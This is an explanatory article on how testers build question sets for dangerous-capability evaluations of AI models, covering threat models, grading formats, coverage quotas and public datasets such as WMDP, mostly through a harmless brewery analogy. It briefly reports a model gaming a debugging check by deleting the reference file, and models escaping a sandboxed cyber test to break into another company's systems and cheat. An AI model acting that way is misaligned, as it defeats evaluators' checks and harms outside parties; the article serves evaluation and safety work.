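# Building Question Sets for Dangerous-Capability Evaluations from Public Datasets, Expert Writing and Earlier Tests

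## What these question sets are and what they must show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Much of this testing uses written questions. A test corpus is the full set of questions and tasks used in one evaluation, along with their answers or grading rules, and each question or task is an item. Testers build a corpus by taking items from public datasets, paying specialists to write new ones, and reworking earlier tests and documents.

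*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Many impressive skills don't meet that standard and don't belong in such a test. Whether a skill meets it depends on who is using the model, since a beginner may gain a lot from advice that an expert already knows. A question set therefore needs a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model could help.

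As a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability, suppose a brewery keeps the recipe for its best-known beer secret, and the harm to prevent is a home brewer copying the beer with a model's help.

### Capability, refusal and inclination

A capability item for the brewery might read: "A dark beer stops fermenting at half its expected strength after a cold night in the cellar. What is the most likely cause?" The grader checks only whether the answer is right. "Capability" is used here as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses it, to mean that the model would usually succeed if it tried, which doesn't imply that it will try.

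A refusal item asks outright for dangerous information, and the grader records only whether the model declined. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes one such test, a set of 542 biology prompts that PhD-level specialists wrote and sorted into three tiers of risk. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the scoring rule. A model earns credit for each of the 398 risky prompts it refuses and each of the 144 benign ones it answers. Wrong or incomplete answers still count as answers, so a model that knew no biology could get full marks.

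Inclination, which researchers usually call propensity, is what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, or when someone pressures it. To test this, the brewery could put a model in charge of its stock lists, leave the recipe in a nearby folder, and watch whether the model sends it to a supplier. The honesty test in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict its own knowledge. Two of the models Meta compared, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, scored 86.4% and 86.3% on a public set of biology questions, but 50% and 87% on honesty. Similarly, *VirtualCrime* (2026), a study of models in a simulated criminal setting, found that two Claude models carried out individual steps about equally well but differed widely in their propensity to do harm.

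In practice, capability tests don't measure capability alone, because a refusal looks like ignorance. Three of Reflection AI's biology tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses questions it could answer appears weaker than it is. One remedy, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions, is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model without its refusal safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly places many biology capability tests after training but before safety measures are added. Another remedy is to drop refused items from the score, but Reflection AI points out that two models that refuse different items are then scored on different questions.

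SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows the benefit of running both kinds of test. SecureBio had access to several variants of OpenAI's model with different safeguards switched on. With the outer biology filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the requests in one hazardous task, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. The early variant's scores on two virology tests, which were about three points above its predecessor's, did not reveal the problem.

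*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored twelve commercial models separately on hazardous knowledge, how well their refusals held, and how usable their answers were once they complied. The correlations between these scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Twelve models are too few to establish how strongly the scores correlate in general, but some models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in how well their refusals held, so the knowledge and refusal scores can't substitute for each other.

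### Who builds corpora, and for which decisions

Developers build some question sets themselves, often with contractors. Meta wrote two of its biology sets with the firm Frontier Design Group and a panel of outside experts. SecureBio supplies tests that Meta, Reflection AI and others run on their own models, and it also tests unreleased models as an outside evaluator. Governments also test models. The Frontier Model Forum's list of published evaluations includes a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 by the British and American AI safety institutes.

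Every question set is supposed to inform a decision. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that builders should identify that decision before writing any items. They derive the threat models from the decision, then the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and then a threshold, the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. They ask that the threshold be convenient to measure and correspond to the threat model, and that experts be able to agree on whether a model has crossed it. They say builders should argue about the threshold during design, because arguing about it after the results are in does far more damage.

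Developers define their capability thresholds in words rather than as test scores. OpenAI defines "High" biological capability as meaningful help to a novice in creating severe biological harm. It applied that label to its ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the definition, and the label triggered extra safeguards. For a later model, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological capability. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

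*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a release that followed from that kind of judgment. As before, Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

The choice of whether to release a model is starker when its weights are downloadable, because nobody can recall the files. Meta and Reflection AI each asked whether its model added risk beyond what other open models already posed. On a 100-item test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Reflection AI's Beam scored 61%, the highest of thirteen models and about twice the 31% reference score for human experts. Reflection AI still rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", its rating for models that make no material difference, partly because four other open models scored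 60% or more. The meaning of a score depends on the comparison the decision-maker chooses, and the same 61% could have supported the opposite decision if Reflection AI had used a fixed threshold.

### Item formats and the cost of grading

Most items take one of four forms.

| Format | Brewery example | Who or what grades | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick the likeliest of four causes of a sour batch | A program compares letters | Writing wrong options that look right |
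| Short answer | Name the gas that makes beer fizz | A program, or a model that accepts "CO2" as well as "carbon dioxide" | Listing every acceptable wording |
| Long answer with rubric | Explain how to rescue a stalled batch | Experts or models, against a list of required points | Expert time, for the rubric and often for the grading |
| Task with checkable output | Write a file that scales a recipe to fit three tanks | A program tests the file | Building and running a secure test environment |

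Multiple choice is popular because grading costs almost nothing. A model that guesses among four options gets 25%, and as Gekker and colleagues complain, the score does not separate guessing, elimination of bad options and real understanding. A stricter variant offers four to ten statements, any number of which may be true. Reflection AI grades it by exact match:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

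Here N is the number of items, Sᵢ is the set of true statements in item i and Ŝᵢ is the set that the model ticked. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so one missed statement means no credit for the item. Ticking at random gets an item with four statements right once in 16 tries on average, and an item with ten statements right once in 1,024.

Multiple-choice scores depend a good deal on whether the questions have one right answer or several. Meta's biology knowledge set has 200 questions with one right answer and 100 with several, and four models that scored between 70% and 77% on the single-answer questions scored between 29% and 42% on the others. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different questions, but the lower chance of guessing correctly would not by itself produce a drop that large.

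Free-text questions give the model no options to choose from, but their answers need a judge. One of Reflection AI's biology tests has 96 free-response items, each with a reference explanation and an expert-written rubric that the tested model never sees. Three other models grade every answer, and the majority decides. This is much cheaper than hiring biologists for each run, but it may not be as good. Jin and colleagues had three experts grade a sample alongside their model judge. The experts agreed closely with one another. The judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues used it only to rank models. Scores inflated by that much can't reliably show whether a model has crossed a fixed capability threshold.

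Tasks with checkable output need no judge. In one Reflection AI task, the model passes only if it satisfies four automatic checks. But an attempt may run for two and a half hours in an isolated environment, and the test has only ten tasks. The checks also have to be sound. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that rewarded output identical to a certain file. The model deleted the file, submitted nothing, and got nearly full marks. Containment can also fail. CSIS describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cyber test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems, where they found information that helped them cheat.

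### Where the items come from

Public datasets cost little, and everyone can run the same ones. Reflection AI ran thirteen models on 408 chemistry questions from WMDP, a public proxy test for weapons-related knowledge, and could compare the results directly. However, the questions or their answers may have been in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Gekker and colleagues cite a model that, when given a public hacking puzzle, wrote out a command and its correct output without running the command. Public questions may also have little relevance to the capability being tested. Gekker and colleagues note that public hacking contests include puzzles about mazes and data structures that have little to do with security.

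An expert-written probe is an item that a specialist writes to test one capability in the threat model, and builders use such probes for their relevance. For one Meta set, specialists chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, wrote 60 full laboratory protocols for them, and turned these into 400 questions. Experts can also supply facts that no model has seen. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test built on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Such results are hard to get in large numbers, and with only 21, each one moves the score by almost five percentage points.

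Adapted items start from an earlier test or document, and the builder changes the format, the wording or the material. In one public biology set that Meta used, the items are published laboratory protocols with a step altered or removed, and the model has to say what would correct the procedure. Adapting is quick, but the new items tend to keep the original's flaws, such as a wrong answer key or a shortcut, which is a feature that lets a model pick the right option without the knowledge being tested. Even carefully made items need work to prevent shortcuts, and SecureBio has revised its Virology Capabilities Test to make it more resistant to them. Rewording an item so that a model can't answer it from memory is also hard. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the new version is different enough when linking it to the old one is harder than solving it, but they admit that this is difficult to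 determine in practice.

### The pull between validity and hazard

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the capability the test is meant to measure. It is a persistent concern here because many safety metrics are proxies for what people want to know, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Reflection AI, for example, says its chemistry score measures knowledge relevant to chemical threats, not the ability to make or use a weapon. The obvious remedy is to ask directly about the dangerous capability.

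That runs into information hazard, the risk that arises from spreading true information. Take three items for the brewery:

- "Which ingredient makes beer bitter?" Anyone may read this, and a right answer says next to nothing about copying the secret beer.
- "A brewer of a similar dark beer finds that fermentation stalls on the fourth day. What should change?" This is a proxy question, about safer knowledge that the builder expects to go together with the secret kind.
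- "The brewery adds its second yeast on the sixth day. Why does the batch fail if the tank is still warm?" This is the most valid item of the three, and a reader learns about the second yeast, its timing and the need for cooling before attempting an answer.

The wrong options and the grading notes reveal more, since a good wrong option is a mistake people really make. A complete rubric for a long answer reveals the most, because it lists what a successful plan must contain and so is nearly a plan itself.

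Builders handle this by giving up some of one to keep some of the other. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the makers of WMDP removed sensitive material before publication so that the test would not itself become a source of harmful information. For the same reason, Reflection AI's contractor left several key indicators out of the rubric for a trial with human participants. The omission is prudent, but it means a plan could satisfy every point in the rubric and still lack something essential. Meta instead uses low-risk organisms, on the assumption that skill with them carries over to their dangerous relatives. That assumption is reasonable, but testing it directly would mean writing the hazardous items that the proxies were meant to avoid.

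Keeping questions private eases the conflict somewhat. Meta sorts its biology tests into public ones, private ones on dual-use skills (useful for both good and harmful ends), and private ones on high-risk work or deliberate proxies for it. A private question can be closer to the dangerous work because fewer people will read it, but that also means fewer people will notice if its answer key is wrong.

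## Deciding what the questions should cover

Builders of a question set need a coverage plan before they collect or write any questions. The plan lists the stages an attacker would have to get through, what the attacker must know or do at each stage, and how many questions each stage gets. Builders derive the plan from the threat model, and many of its choices are educated guesses.

### From a threat model to item quotas

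Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out a method for planning cyber tests that also works in other fields. Builders state what skills, tools and resources they assume the attacker has. They trace the kill chain, the sequence of steps from the first preparations to the harm. They then look for bottlenecks, the steps that hold attackers back and where a model's help would matter most, and match evaluations to those steps.

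For the brewery, the harm is a copy of the dark beer that regular drinkers can't tell from the original. Suppose the builders can afford 60 items. They score each stage from 0 to 3 for how hard the copier would find it without a model, and from 0 to 3 for how much a model might help. Then they multiply the two scores and share out the items in proportion:

Items for stage s = N × (dₛ × hₛ) / Σ(d × h)

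N is the total number of items, d is difficulty and h is possible help. The table gives the result for a hobbyist and for the head brewer of a rival firm.

| Stage | What the copier must know or do | Hobbyist: d × h | Items | Rival: d × h | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the ingredients | Work out the malts, hops and yeast from taste and label | 2 × 3 | 18 | 2 × 3 | 30 |
| Get supplies | Find a seller of the right yeast | 1 × 2 | 6 | 0 × 2 | 0 |
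| Ferment | Control temperature and timing | 3 × 2 | 18 | 1 × 2 | 10 |
| Compare | Tell how the copy differs from the original | 2 × 1 | 6 | 0 × 1 | 0 |
| Stay unnoticed | Buy and sell without the brewery hearing of it | 2 × 2 | 12 | 2 × 2 | 20 |

The same harm leads to two quite different question sets, and a score on one would be a poor guide to the score on the other. Assigning zero questions to an area is risky, because if the builders have overestimated the rival's skill there, no question will reveal the mistake. The formula also makes the scores look more certain than they are. Builders who don't use it still end up with quotas, sometimes without having chosen them.

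### What earlier question sets left out

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bacterial Biothreat Schema, a detailed plan for what biology questions should cover. The researchers work at Nemesys Insights and at Frontier Design Group, the firm that helped Meta write two of its biology sets. They had three complaints about earlier question sets.

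A percentage score can be misleading when the questions are related to each other. A model could fail three quarters of a set but correctly answer the quarter that together explains how to carry out one whole task, so a score of 25% would understate the danger. The score can also overstate progress. If twenty brewing questions all depend on knowing how to read a sugar gauge, a model that learns this one skill could appear to improve much more than it has.

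Ackerman and colleagues also object that earlier sets treat all attackers alike, and that WMDP, for example, leans towards sophisticated threats. A state weapons programme and a small extremist cell would ask a model for different things. They want more attention paid to low-skilled attackers, who they think are more likely to try, have more to gain from a model, and can still do substantial harm. They concede that this focus makes the dual-use problem worse, because a low-skilled attacker's questions may look exactly like an innocent beginner's.

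Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, would instead test first for capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, even though biosafety practice usually gives more attention to smaller and more common risks. They write mainly about models trained on biological data. The two groups disagree about whether a plan should give more weight to how likely an attack is or to how bad it could get. Neither group quantifies likelihood or severity, so a builder who can build only one corpus has to judge which matters more.

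Once builders have picked an attacker, they have to define that attacker precisely enough to write test items. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, defines a non-expert as someone with "some, albeit minimal, technical education or training" in a relevant science. This definition excludes complete beginners. Amazon's cyber threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, assumes a moderately skilled attacker, such as one with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking.

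The skill level a plan covers affects the kind of items it needs as well as their difficulty. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), models give non-experts easier access to information, but a lack of hands-on skill still holds them back. Experts in neighbouring fields can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, and experts in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A plan for experts in the field therefore needs many troubleshooting items and few on basic facts. For beginners, written items of any kind don't show whether they could do the lab work.

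The remaining complaint was that earlier sets cover only biology, while an attacker also has to choose a target and avoid the police. These steps interact with the technical ones, just as a home brewer has to worry about a supplier gossiping only if the recipe needs a rare yeast. Ackerman and colleagues also cover the decision to attack at all, because access to a model might make somebody confident enough to try.

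### Building the Bacterial Biothreat Schema

The framework has five levels. In a brewery, for example, a category is a broad area of activity, such as fermentation, and an element is a part of it, such as temperature control. A task is a specific activity, such as cooling a full tank. A query is a question someone doing the task might ask ("How fast can I cool it?"), and a prompt is the exact wording given to the model. The schema itself consists of the top two levels, and the 2025 paper covers the levels down to queries.

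The team drafted the categories and elements, then had the draft corrected by ten biosecurity experts, whose backgrounds included microbiology, public health, intelligence and the FBI. The corrected version has 9 categories and 27 elements. The team avoided the usual word "chain" because the real process loops back and has many alternative routes.

The same ten experts then listed the tasks an attacker would have to do for each element. The team asked for tasks that were specific to biological attacks and would stay relevant for at least five years. After merging duplicates, the team had a list of 117 tasks, which it shares only with vetted users. The experts marked each task as essential or merely helpful, as technical, operational or both, and as general or dependent on the attacker's choices. They also guessed how much AI could help with each task, from "None" to "Extensive".

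That last guess affected the quotas. Every task went to at least three question writers, including at least one expert, but a task rated "Extensive" went to five, including at least two experts. Each writer aimed for about 5 to 15 queries per task. Ackerman and colleagues call the ratings "hardly a definitive judgment", and experts have misjudged AI's abilities before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 biology and biosecurity experts predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but testing then showed that it already had. A task that the experts wrongly rated low would have got fewer writers, and so probably fewer questions.

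Seven experts and eight non-experts wrote 2,991 queries, about 26 per task. The non-experts were graduate students or people of similar ability with little or no technical background in biology. The team included them to imitate attackers without much expertise, who may ask questions that experts would not think to ask. They were imperfect stand-ins because at least two were taking degrees that covered terrorism and probably knew more about attacks than most beginners do.

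### From 2,991 queries to 1,361

Researchers on the project then cut more than half of the queries. Ackerman and colleagues explain the reasons but not how many queries were cut for each.

Ackerman and colleagues dropped queries that they judged easy to answer without AI, because answering them correctly shows no uplift. This makes sense for experts, but less so for low-skilled attackers, who may struggle to find or put together information that a researcher considers easy to get. They themselves note that a model would also provide uplift by finding public information far faster than a person could.

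The team dropped queries that made no sense. When several queries covered the same thing, they kept one or merged them so that a single piece of knowledge would not count several times. Some queries were so specific that they read like finished prompts, and the team saved those for the next stage.

Another group of queries applied to terrorism in general, and the team set these aside for other safety tests. This keeps the corpus about biology and avoids measuring the same general skill in every domain. But it also removes some of the operational material that the team had criticized earlier sets for lacking. The biology corpus alone therefore doesn't measure how much a model helps with those general steps.

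The 1,361 remaining queries cover the nine categories unevenly. Acquisition and production together have 547, or 40%. The category for choosing an agent has 133 queries for 8 tasks, about 17 per task, while operational security (how attackers avoid discovery) has 95 for 13 tasks, about 7 per task. Removing general terrorism questions probably explains some of that gap. If a final score counted every query equally, choosing an agent would count for more than avoiding discovery, though it has fewer tasks. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, which the team later built from the schema, has the same problem unless its scoring adjusts the weights.

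### Two models with 40 and 50 right answers

Ackerman and colleagues use an example to argue for grouping questions. Two models answer the same 100 questions, and model 1 gets 40 right while model 2 gets 50. When the questions are sorted into ten groups of ten, model 1 has four right in every group, while model 2 has all ten right in five groups and none in the other five. They ask which model poses the greater risk but do not answer.

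The answer depends on what the groups are and who is using the model. Suppose the groups are ten stages of copying the beer, all of them necessary, and that the share of right answers in each is, very crudely, the chance that the model gets the user through that stage. A beginner who needs help with every stage succeeds about once in 10,000 tries with model 1 (0.4¹⁰) and never with model 2. A professional who needs no help with the five stages where model 2 fails will succeed every time with model 2, but only about once in 100 tries with model 1 (0.4⁵). Model 1, despite its lower score, is therefore slightly more dangerous when the user is a beginner, while model 2 is far more dangerous when the user is a professional.

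This supports the complaints about unconnected questions and about treating all attackers alike. It doesn't support the one about missing operational steps, because a stage with no questions doesn't affect either model's score. The ten groups in the original example are measures of risk, such as accuracy, novelty and potential damage, rather than tasks or stages. The example therefore shows that a total can hide important differences, but not that tasks are the best way to group questions.

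### Plans from design principles and policy documents

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, start from design principles. Their benchmark has three tasks for AI agents, which are models that can use software tools, and they propose seven principles for tests of this kind. Three of these concern coverage:

- The test should measure capabilities that could help someone cause significant biological harm, while keeping information hazards low. Its threat models should draw on past bioterrorism attempts as well as on new technology.
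- The tasks should sample a diverse range of capabilities.
- The tasks should correspond to steps on a single path to harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete the path.

The other four are about how to run the test. Models should have the tools they would have in practice, scoring should be objective and reproducible, the test should be quick to run on many models, and there should be a human baseline, which is the score of a precisely defined group of people on the same tasks.

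The two sets of principles conflict, because the quickest and most reproducible grader is a program, and programs can check only some kinds of work. Liu and colleagues admit that their three tasks do not cover the whole path, and that an agent can complete them largely by writing code. Steps that involve dealing with people or laboratory work are harder for a program to score, so they are easy to leave out.

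For *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) derived eight categories of risk from policy documents: the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization guidance, two American executive orders and the EU's AI Act. Two computational biologists then led the writing of candidate scenarios, with help from language models. The team kept only scenarios whose answers could be scored against published laboratory measurements, and 30 remained after a further expert review.

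The requirement for measurements makes the scoring much more reliable, but it also affected how many scenarios each category has. Two categories have six scenarios each, while agriculture and ecology has one. Wang and colleagues weight every scenario equally in the overall score, so those two categories make up 40% of it and agriculture and ecology about 3%. The categories come from the policy documents, but their weights depend heavily on which measurements other laboratories had already made.

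Pannu and colleagues also start from policy, specifically American rules on dual-use research, because they argue that evaluations should test capabilities rather than particular pathogens or threat scenarios. They cite a National Academies panel which concluded that trying to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology is futile. If the panel is right, a detailed path like the one in the Bacterial Biothreat Schema may describe an attack that nobody would carry out that way.

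A list of capabilities should age better than a list of steps. But research rules cover what scientists do in laboratories, so a plan based on them alone has no obvious place for obtaining supplies or hiding from the police. Such a plan also doesn't identify the attacker, and question writers can't sensibly decide how hard the items should be without knowing who the attacker is. Capability lists seem better for checking whether a plan has missed something than for setting its quotas.

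### Cyber plans and the stages of an attack

Planners of cyber evaluations can study many real attacks, which gives them an advantage over biologists. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used a standard chain of seven stages, from reconnaissance, when attackers study the target, to whatever they do once inside. The Google DeepMind team examined over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident records, and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. They favoured kinds that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

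To find the bottlenecks, the team asked ten of Google's security experts to assess thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards. For each stage, an expert estimated the working days and expenses that a median Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. Any stage that took at least 10% of the total counted as a bottleneck. Weaponization, in which attackers prepare their malicious code, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks, and installation in two.

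Rodriguez and colleagues then picked 50 private hacking challenges to match the bottlenecks. They reported that existing tests concentrate on exploiting software flaws and often overlook how attackers avoid detection and keep their access. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by now an old model, solved 11 of the 50 challenges, but that total hides differences between skills. Its success rate was 40% on operational security and only about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. A corpus of only exploitation challenges would not have measured what the model was best at.

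In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) started with five levels of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and combined them with types of target and methods of attack. They discarded combinations that were unrealistic, near-duplicates or unlikely to benefit from AI. From the rest, they chose nine scenarios, favouring those that had been common in the past. In two pairs, the scenarios differ from each other only in the size of the target, to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger victims.

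They split each scenario into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and generally left out a step if failing at it would not ruin the attack. Then they looked for tests to match the steps. Of about two dozen cyber benchmarks they kept two, mainly because many of the others used multiple-choice questions or were graded by a model. They found nothing suitable for social engineering (tricking people), so they had to estimate AI's effect on it from scores on hacking tasks. Their plan at least shows this gap, so anyone commissioning new items would know where to start.

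Murray and colleagues' estimates did not show AI consistently giving more help to either weak or strong attackers. They warn against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but the result is a reason not to plan for novices alone. Yet the Frontier Model Forum finds that developers' cyber frameworks focus largely on low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss thresholds for the most skilled and best-funded groups, which could do the most harm.

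### What the planners can't know

As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody on their team or among their experts has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. They relied on past cases, deduction, and experts who had assessed real threats for governments or studied them as scholars. This helps with known methods, but they point out that a determined attacker may be more motivated than they were to find a new one. They therefore want benchmarks used alongside red teaming, in which people play the attacker and try things the questions don't cover.

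Evidence that could correct a plan is scarce in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biology, unlike cyber, has no database of attacks to consult, so experts have to reason about attacks that never happened. Some relevant evidence exists, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that governments and others keep key facts about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks confidential, so an outside team may be guessing at something an intelligence agency already knows.

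A rule that favours attacks common in past records will tend to leave out methods that only become practical because of AI, which are a large part of what these tests should catch. Regular revision helps somewhat, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* calls for periodic threat-modelling exercises so that its assessments have appropriate coverage. But revision makes scores harder to compare over time, which is a good reason for Ackerman and colleagues to want tasks that last five years. Keeping the task list fixed while replacing the questions under it is a reasonable compromise, as long as someone also checks the list.

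Experts also disagree about which steps matter most, even in cyber. Murray and colleagues had nine experts estimate how AI would change a single ransomware scenario. The experts' answers varied widely on quantities such as the number of attackers, and varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder. In the Google DeepMind study, only one or two experts estimated the cost of each attack, and excluding a single case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, lowers the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500.

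*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends structured discussion among varied experts, including specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them. These discussions can show where and why the experts disagree, though they may not settle who is right. Builders can also test a long stretch of the attack at once, so that the result doesn't depend on having picked the right bottlenecks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls this threat simulation.

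Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does something close to this. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes two cyber ranges, or simulated networks for a model to attack. One has 32 linked steps and the other has 7. The steps in the longer range form nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so a model that gets stuck still earns credit for how far it got. AISI later found that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the longer range in 6 of 10 attempts and the shorter one in 3 of 10. Such results are much more direct evidence of what a model can do than answers to any set of separate questions. But each range simulates only one kind of target, and biology has no equivalent that is both safe and cheap, so people planning biology evaluations still have to decide which steps deserve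 the most questions.

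## Selecting questions from public datasets

Builders can fill part of a coverage plan with published questions. They list candidate datasets, match questions to the stages of the plan, check each dataset's licence and version, draw a sample, and record where every question came from. Matching removes irrelevant questions, and the records help if someone later suspects contamination.

### What the main public sets measure

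WMDP's questions cover knowledge an attacker might need, but most public question sets in biology and computer security have nothing to do with attackers. MMLU, for example, is a general exam in many subjects, including college biology and virology. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used MMLU as a harmless comparison, to test whether a model could still answer ordinary biology questions after losing hazardous knowledge.

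Comparing a model's scores on hazardous and harmless questions can mislead if the harmless questions come from a single exam. GPT-4 scored 82% on WMDP's biology questions, 94% on MMLU's college biology and only 58% on MMLU's virology. The low virology score seems more likely to come from unusually hard or faulty questions than from a lack of knowledge. Comparing WMDP with the virology exam alone would make GPT-4 appear to know far more about biological weapons than about viruses in general.

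LAB-Bench, from 2024, tests everyday research work such as reading figures, searching databases and finding errors in laboratory protocols. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) say in *LABBench2* that the original made some concessions, such as using multiple choice to simplify grading and showing figures without the paper around them. In their new version, the model often has to find the right paper itself and answer in its own words. Models score 26 to 46 points lower on it than on the original.

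GPQA consists of science questions that experts designed to resist web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields scored 34% despite spending over half an hour on average with full web access. Experts in the right field scored 65%.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests reading with questions made from the titles of biomedical papers. The model reads the paper's abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses the same questions without the abstracts, so they test the model's ability to find evidence instead.

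*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 tasks from four public hacking contests. Contestants must find a weakness in a program or website and use it to retrieve a secret string. Each task comes with the time the fastest human team needed, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. This time measures difficulty more objectively than the points organisers assign in advance.

Several biology sets came out in 2026. Liu and colleagues created up to ten versions of each of ABC-Bench's three tasks and collected 175 hours of expert attempts for comparison. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) covers the design of laboratory procedures for copying DNA, and LifeSciBench has realistic, expert-level tasks from across the life sciences. But builders can't always get the sets that papers describe. Only two example evaluations from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) are public, and access to the full set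 of 107 is restricted.

| Set | Purpose | Size and format | Possible use in a corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Measure knowledge close to weapons and cyberattack knowledge, and test its removal | 3,668 four-option questions | Knowledge items for many stages |
| LAB-Bench | Measure practical biology research skills | Multiple choice, including 108 protocol questions | Troubleshooting items |
| GPQA | Measure expert-level science reasoning | 448 four-option questions | General scientific ability, with no link to an attack |
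| MMLU biology | Measure textbook knowledge | Four-option questions | Harmless comparison |
| PubMedQA | Measure understanding of research abstracts | 1,000 expert-labelled questions, and many more without expert labels | Harmless comparison for reading |
| Cybench | Measure hacking skill | 40 tasks with checkable answers | Technical stages of a cyber plan |
| LABBench2 | Measure research skills in realistic conditions | 1,912 tasks | Finding and using sources, troubleshooting |
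| ABC-Bench | Measure biology skills of AI agents | 3 tasks, up to 10 versions each | Steps that an agent can do in software |

### How experts built WMDP

Li and colleagues released WMDP in 2024 because existing tests of hazardous knowledge were private and covered only a few paths to harm. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cyberattacks. Developing it cost over $200,000, or about $55 a question.

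For WMDP, academics and technical consultants first wrote threat models. The one for cyberattacks has four stages, from studying the target to keeping control of it, and the one for chemistry runs from buying materials to using the weapon. The specialists then wrote questions that an attacker might face at these stages. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Checkers from elsewhere are less likely to share the writer's assumptions. However, subject experts don't necessarily notice shortcuts, and WMDP turned out to contain some.

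The questions avoid the most dangerous knowledge and approach it in three ways. For the brewery's secret beer, they would look like this:

- A precursor is something people learn on the way to the hazardous knowledge, such as how to keep a yeast culture alive.
- A neighbour belongs to the same topic but is less sensitive, such as how a similar dark beer ferments.
- A component is one part of the whole, such as how long to roast one of the malts.

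Experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team dropped them immediately. Most of the worries were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those fields for sensitive content. Lawyers also helped check the set against US export controls.

Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biology questions from WMDP and kept them private to test whether the public questions could stand in for them. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team removed much of its hazardous knowledge. The team concludes that WMDP is a reasonable proxy, but two versions of one small model are weak evidence for a method that others still dispute.

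WMDP's other purpose was unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues' method cut Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score from 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered its overall MMLU score by only one point. But its MMLU virology score fell from 52% to 26%, so the method also removed ordinary knowledge of viruses.

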